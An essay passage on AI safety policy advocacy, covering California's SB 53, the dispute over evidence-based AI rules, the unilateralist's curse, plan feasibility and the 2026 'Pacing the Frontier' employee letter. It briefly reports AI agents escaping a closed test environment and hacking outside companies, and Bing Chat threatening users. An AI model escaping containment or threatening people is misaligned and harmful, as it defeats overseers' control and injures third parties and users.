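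Other states provide limited evidence that narrow bills pass more easily. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted only a dozen AI safety bills in nine states that year, alongside 33 broad consumer protection bills that failed to gain traction. But the consumer bills differed in subject as well as breadth. Illinois has since enacted the yearly audits that California dropped, so a provision given up in one state can still become law in another.

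### Should rules wait for proof of harm?

Newsom's call for empirical evidence is part of a wider dispute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several similar demands. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AGI, because there is no past data to check estimates against. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a risk to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

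Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence leaves too much out. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are hard to measure. A system can also work well until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights. Industries have also delayed rules in the past by calling for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

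Their alternative depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute for AI safety.

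The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to policies that commit a government heavily, and they too want incident reporting and a registry, though they don't say what regulators should do about either. The two sides still disagree, partly about how light process rules are. Casper and colleagues point out that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what these rules would require. They also respond to people who fear a slippery slope towards strict regulation, arguing that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

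That answer is reasonable but somewhat too simple. An independent assessment can be expensive, and one of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors', which could affect the damages the developer has to pay. Policymakers can also overreact to an alarming report. Still, a registration requirement is much easier to defend than a ban when the evidence is limited.

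The wording of a process rule determines what evidence it produces. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore probably not have to report an escape like this one on that ground, though it might have to on another, such as a model deceiving its developer. One of the 13 changes restricted some categories to incidents that caused actual harm, which removed some of the early warnings that make such reports useful.

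### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a rule is worth 6 points if a danger is real and -4 if it isn't, and an advocate thinks the two are equally likely. Backing the rule now is worth 1 point on average. If a study will settle the question within a year, she can wait and back the rule only if the danger is real. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (6 − *L*) on average, where *L* is the number of points lost by starting a year late if the danger is real. If *L* is 1, waiting is worth 2.5 points, so she should wait. If *L* is 5, perhaps because the harm would be irreversible by then, waiting is worth only 0.5 points, so she should back the rule now. The two choices are equal when *L* is 4.

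If nobody is doing the study, she will lose a year by waiting and be just as unsure at the end of it. She should then first back the study itself, or a reporting rule that would produce the same information. She should also ask whether any realistic result would change her mind. If not, she gains nothing by waiting for it.

The International AI Safety Report warns of risks in both acting early and waiting, in a passage quoted in 2025 by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if AI's abilities jump suddenly, a society that waited may be unprepared or unable to reduce the risk at all. Waiting therefore makes the most sense for rules that are hard to reverse and aimed at slow, repairable harms.

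### One mistaken group out of ten

An advocate who has weighed all this may still be wrong, and several groups deciding separately can make a mistake more likely to have consequences. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one of them wrongly judges it to be good. With *N* independent people, each with a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is

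1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten groups each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful plan to be good, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This can happen even if no group is selfish or careless. Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most.

The same problem can also block good plans. If all ten groups have to agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, at least one will block it 65 per cent of the time. Giving every member of a coalition a veto therefore replaces the risk that one member pushes a bad plan through with the risk that one member blocks a good one.

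The curse is weaker for an ordinary bill than the formula suggests, because one endorsement rarely passes a law. But a single group can get a bill introduced, or make an idea so unpopular that nobody else can use it for years. Groups' errors are also seldom independent. Groups that share funders, friends and forecasts may be wrong together, so counting ten of them as ten separate opinions would be misleading.

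Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The groups can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If that's impractical, each can correct its own estimate by supposing it is the only one in favour and asking what the others may have seen. Or a group can keep its opinion but defer in its actions, for instance to existing law or a majority vote, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists paused some genetic research until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

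Deferring to others has a drawback. The table shows what happens when a plan needs a given number of backers among ten independent groups. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of backing a harmful plan and a 60 per cent chance of backing a good one.

*Invented chances, for illustration only*

| Backers needed | A harmful plan goes ahead | A good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | over 99.9% |
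| 3 | 7% | 99% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 63% |

Requiring three backers looks like a good compromise here. But if a good plan is so unusual that each group has only a 20 per cent chance of recognising it as good, the requirement lowers its chance of going ahead from 89 to 32 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, though they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One maverick they cite is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better methods already hold people back enough. It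 recommends specific arguments about harm over a general rule of deference.

A commenter on that post offers advocates a sensible compromise, which is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group can develop and publish an unpopular analysis alone, then look for a few backers who reached the same view by different routes before it starts a campaign. This works less well if publishing the idea is dangerous.

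### The right plan or the winnable one

Some advocates ask for what they think is needed, and others ask for what they think they can get. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, takes the first approach. He told Axios' *First look* that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

There is a good case for publicly backing a plan even when it looks unlikely to succeed. If every expert softens their advice to suit the politics, politicians never learn what the experts believe. The plan may also be the best one available. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher quoted by TheZvi, at first thought too many improbable things had to go right for Plan A to work. He later decided he had confused an unrealistic plan with a hard problem.

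People who prefer winnable steps can point to SB 53 as an example of what a plan can achieve only if it passes. The law is in force, companies have to publish information under it, and officials are learning how to handle incident reports.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how close the choice can be. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 points and a weak one 4. A campaign for the weak law succeeds half the time, so it is worth 2 points on average. A campaign for the strong law wins it 10 per cent of the time and gets the weak law as a compromise 20 per cent of the time, so it is worth 1.8 points. If the chance of compromise rises to 30 per cent, the ambitious campaign is worth 2.2 points, making it the better choice. The decision therefore depends on how often a failed campaign for the strong law still produces the weak one, and the California case can't be used to settle that.

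A small victory could also make legislators think they have dealt with the problem. That has not happened to the sponsors of the three main state laws. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. Its five signatories, including Wiener, added that this should not replace action by governments. But we can infer little from five committed sponsors about the hundreds of colleagues who voted for the laws, some of whom may well have moved on.

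Low feasibility is a reason to spend less on campaigning for a plan, but it does not make the plan worse. An advocate can say openly which plan she thinks is needed and which part of it she wants this year. Opponents may use the larger plan to attack the smaller step, but their attack may be more effective if they discover that she tried to hide the larger plan.

### The sentence that most people will hear

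Most people who have an opinion about a plan will not have read it. TheZvi expected readers to reduce Plan A to a few points, starting with "slow down AI" and "make a deal with China". Axios summarized it as slowing everything down. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic, read it as a proposal to pause while people work out what to do. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, replied that it has developers move quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pause only then.

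Before backing a plan, an advocate can write down the one-sentence version that a hurried reporter or an opponent would use, then judge that sentence as if it were the whole plan. A government could follow "slow AI down" by stopping its own companies without checking anyone else's, and even people sympathetic to a slowdown doubt that version. By contrast, "big AI companies must publish their safety plans" covers most of SB 53, so little would go wrong if a legislator remembered only that. SB 1047 fared worse because many people heard about a "kill switch" but not that it applied only to models under the developer's direct control.

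This test favours simple plans, but some problems need complicated ones. For those, the advocate can at least choose a short sentence that contains the main safeguard, such as "build the means to check each other first, then slow down together". She can also ask a few strangers to read her summary and tell her the next day what they remember.

### Backing a direction without a mechanism

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later, including those of senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible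 to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

SB 1047 specified duties, deadlines and penalties, and each gave somebody a reason to object. The signers of this letter endorsed a direction without specifying a mechanism or calling for development to slow down now. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises that choice because people could sign without agreeing on how large the risks are or whether it is time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who now works at OpenAI, signed it too. He said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

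The letter's broad support comes partly from its ambiguous wording. One signer thought that humanity had to slow down to survive, while another said he was not in favour of stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter progress but criticised its "softpedaling". He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while some signers meant human extinction. Zvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate, and thinks clearer wording would have lost many signatures. Tim Fist, co-author of the 23 low-regret recommendations, points out that the letter neither specifies an intervention nor contains evidence that would convince lawmakers.

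Zvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn figures, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were more likely to sign. The letter is good evidence that many influential insiders are worried, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

Even this careful request was distorted when shortened. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the signers had not called for a stop or a pause, but CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), gave readers the opposite impression.

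Endorsing a direction makes sense early on, when people agree that a tool is missing but not on what it should look like. It also makes it politically safer for politicians to act. A reader of Zvi's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers wrote that public signals like this let them consider a much wider range of actions. Another reader doubted that the letter would change government policy, and recalled that physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had had little influence. The main danger is that somebody else will choose the mechanism. Until a plan has a mechanism, nobody can list the assumptions it depends on, so a careful signer should also say which mechanisms she would oppose.

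### Support with conditions

An advocate who isn't ready to endorse a whole plan can back one part of it. Research on verification is a good candidate because both Plan A and MIRI's treaty need it. She should say clearly that she backs only that part, or reporters will count her as a supporter of the rest.

She can also support a plan conditionally. Trade groups opposed SB 53 "unless amended", which gave them more influence over the text than a flat refusal would have. Supporters can likewise name the amendments they need. A demand can also specify when it ends. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until stated conditions were met. According to *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, more than 50,000 people signed the call.

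Vitalik Buterin, whom TheZvi quotes, suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance should agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of the triggers occurred within a set time, they would become much more open to a slowdown. Each side could accept this because it expects its own forecast to be right. TheZvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past several supposed red lines in AI. Writing the triggers into law would help, although a legislature could repeal the law.

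Publishing a plan for criticism commits an advocate to even less. TheZvi recommends reading Plan A and working on its problems, but says plainly that he does not endorse it. Many ambitious plans probably deserve the same treatment. The draft should be clearly labeled as a request for criticism, because readers may otherwise think the advocate is campaigning for it.

A group that backs a plan should announce what would make it withdraw its support. Otherwise it may accept a long series of small concessions that each look tolerable. If each of 13 amendments removed a tenth of a bill's remaining value, only about a quarter of the original value would be left (0.9¹³).

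The conditions have to be as specific as a trigger in a law. Ramez Naam, who opposes Plan A, said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid progress, a risk of losing control, and AI systems plausibly inclined to act against people. TheZvi doubts that any evidence would satisfy him. They could have avoided much of this argument by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would count.

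A group that backs a law like SB 53 could promise to withdraw its support if legislators removed incident reports or whistleblower protection. It could reconsider if the state's first two yearly summaries of incidents, due from January 2027, contained nothing that companies had not already made public. It could also commit to backing a federal law instead if Congress offered one that included independent audits and left stronger state laws in place. It should say whether withdrawing support would mean falling silent or campaigning for repeal, because legislators who take a political risk on its advice will want to know.
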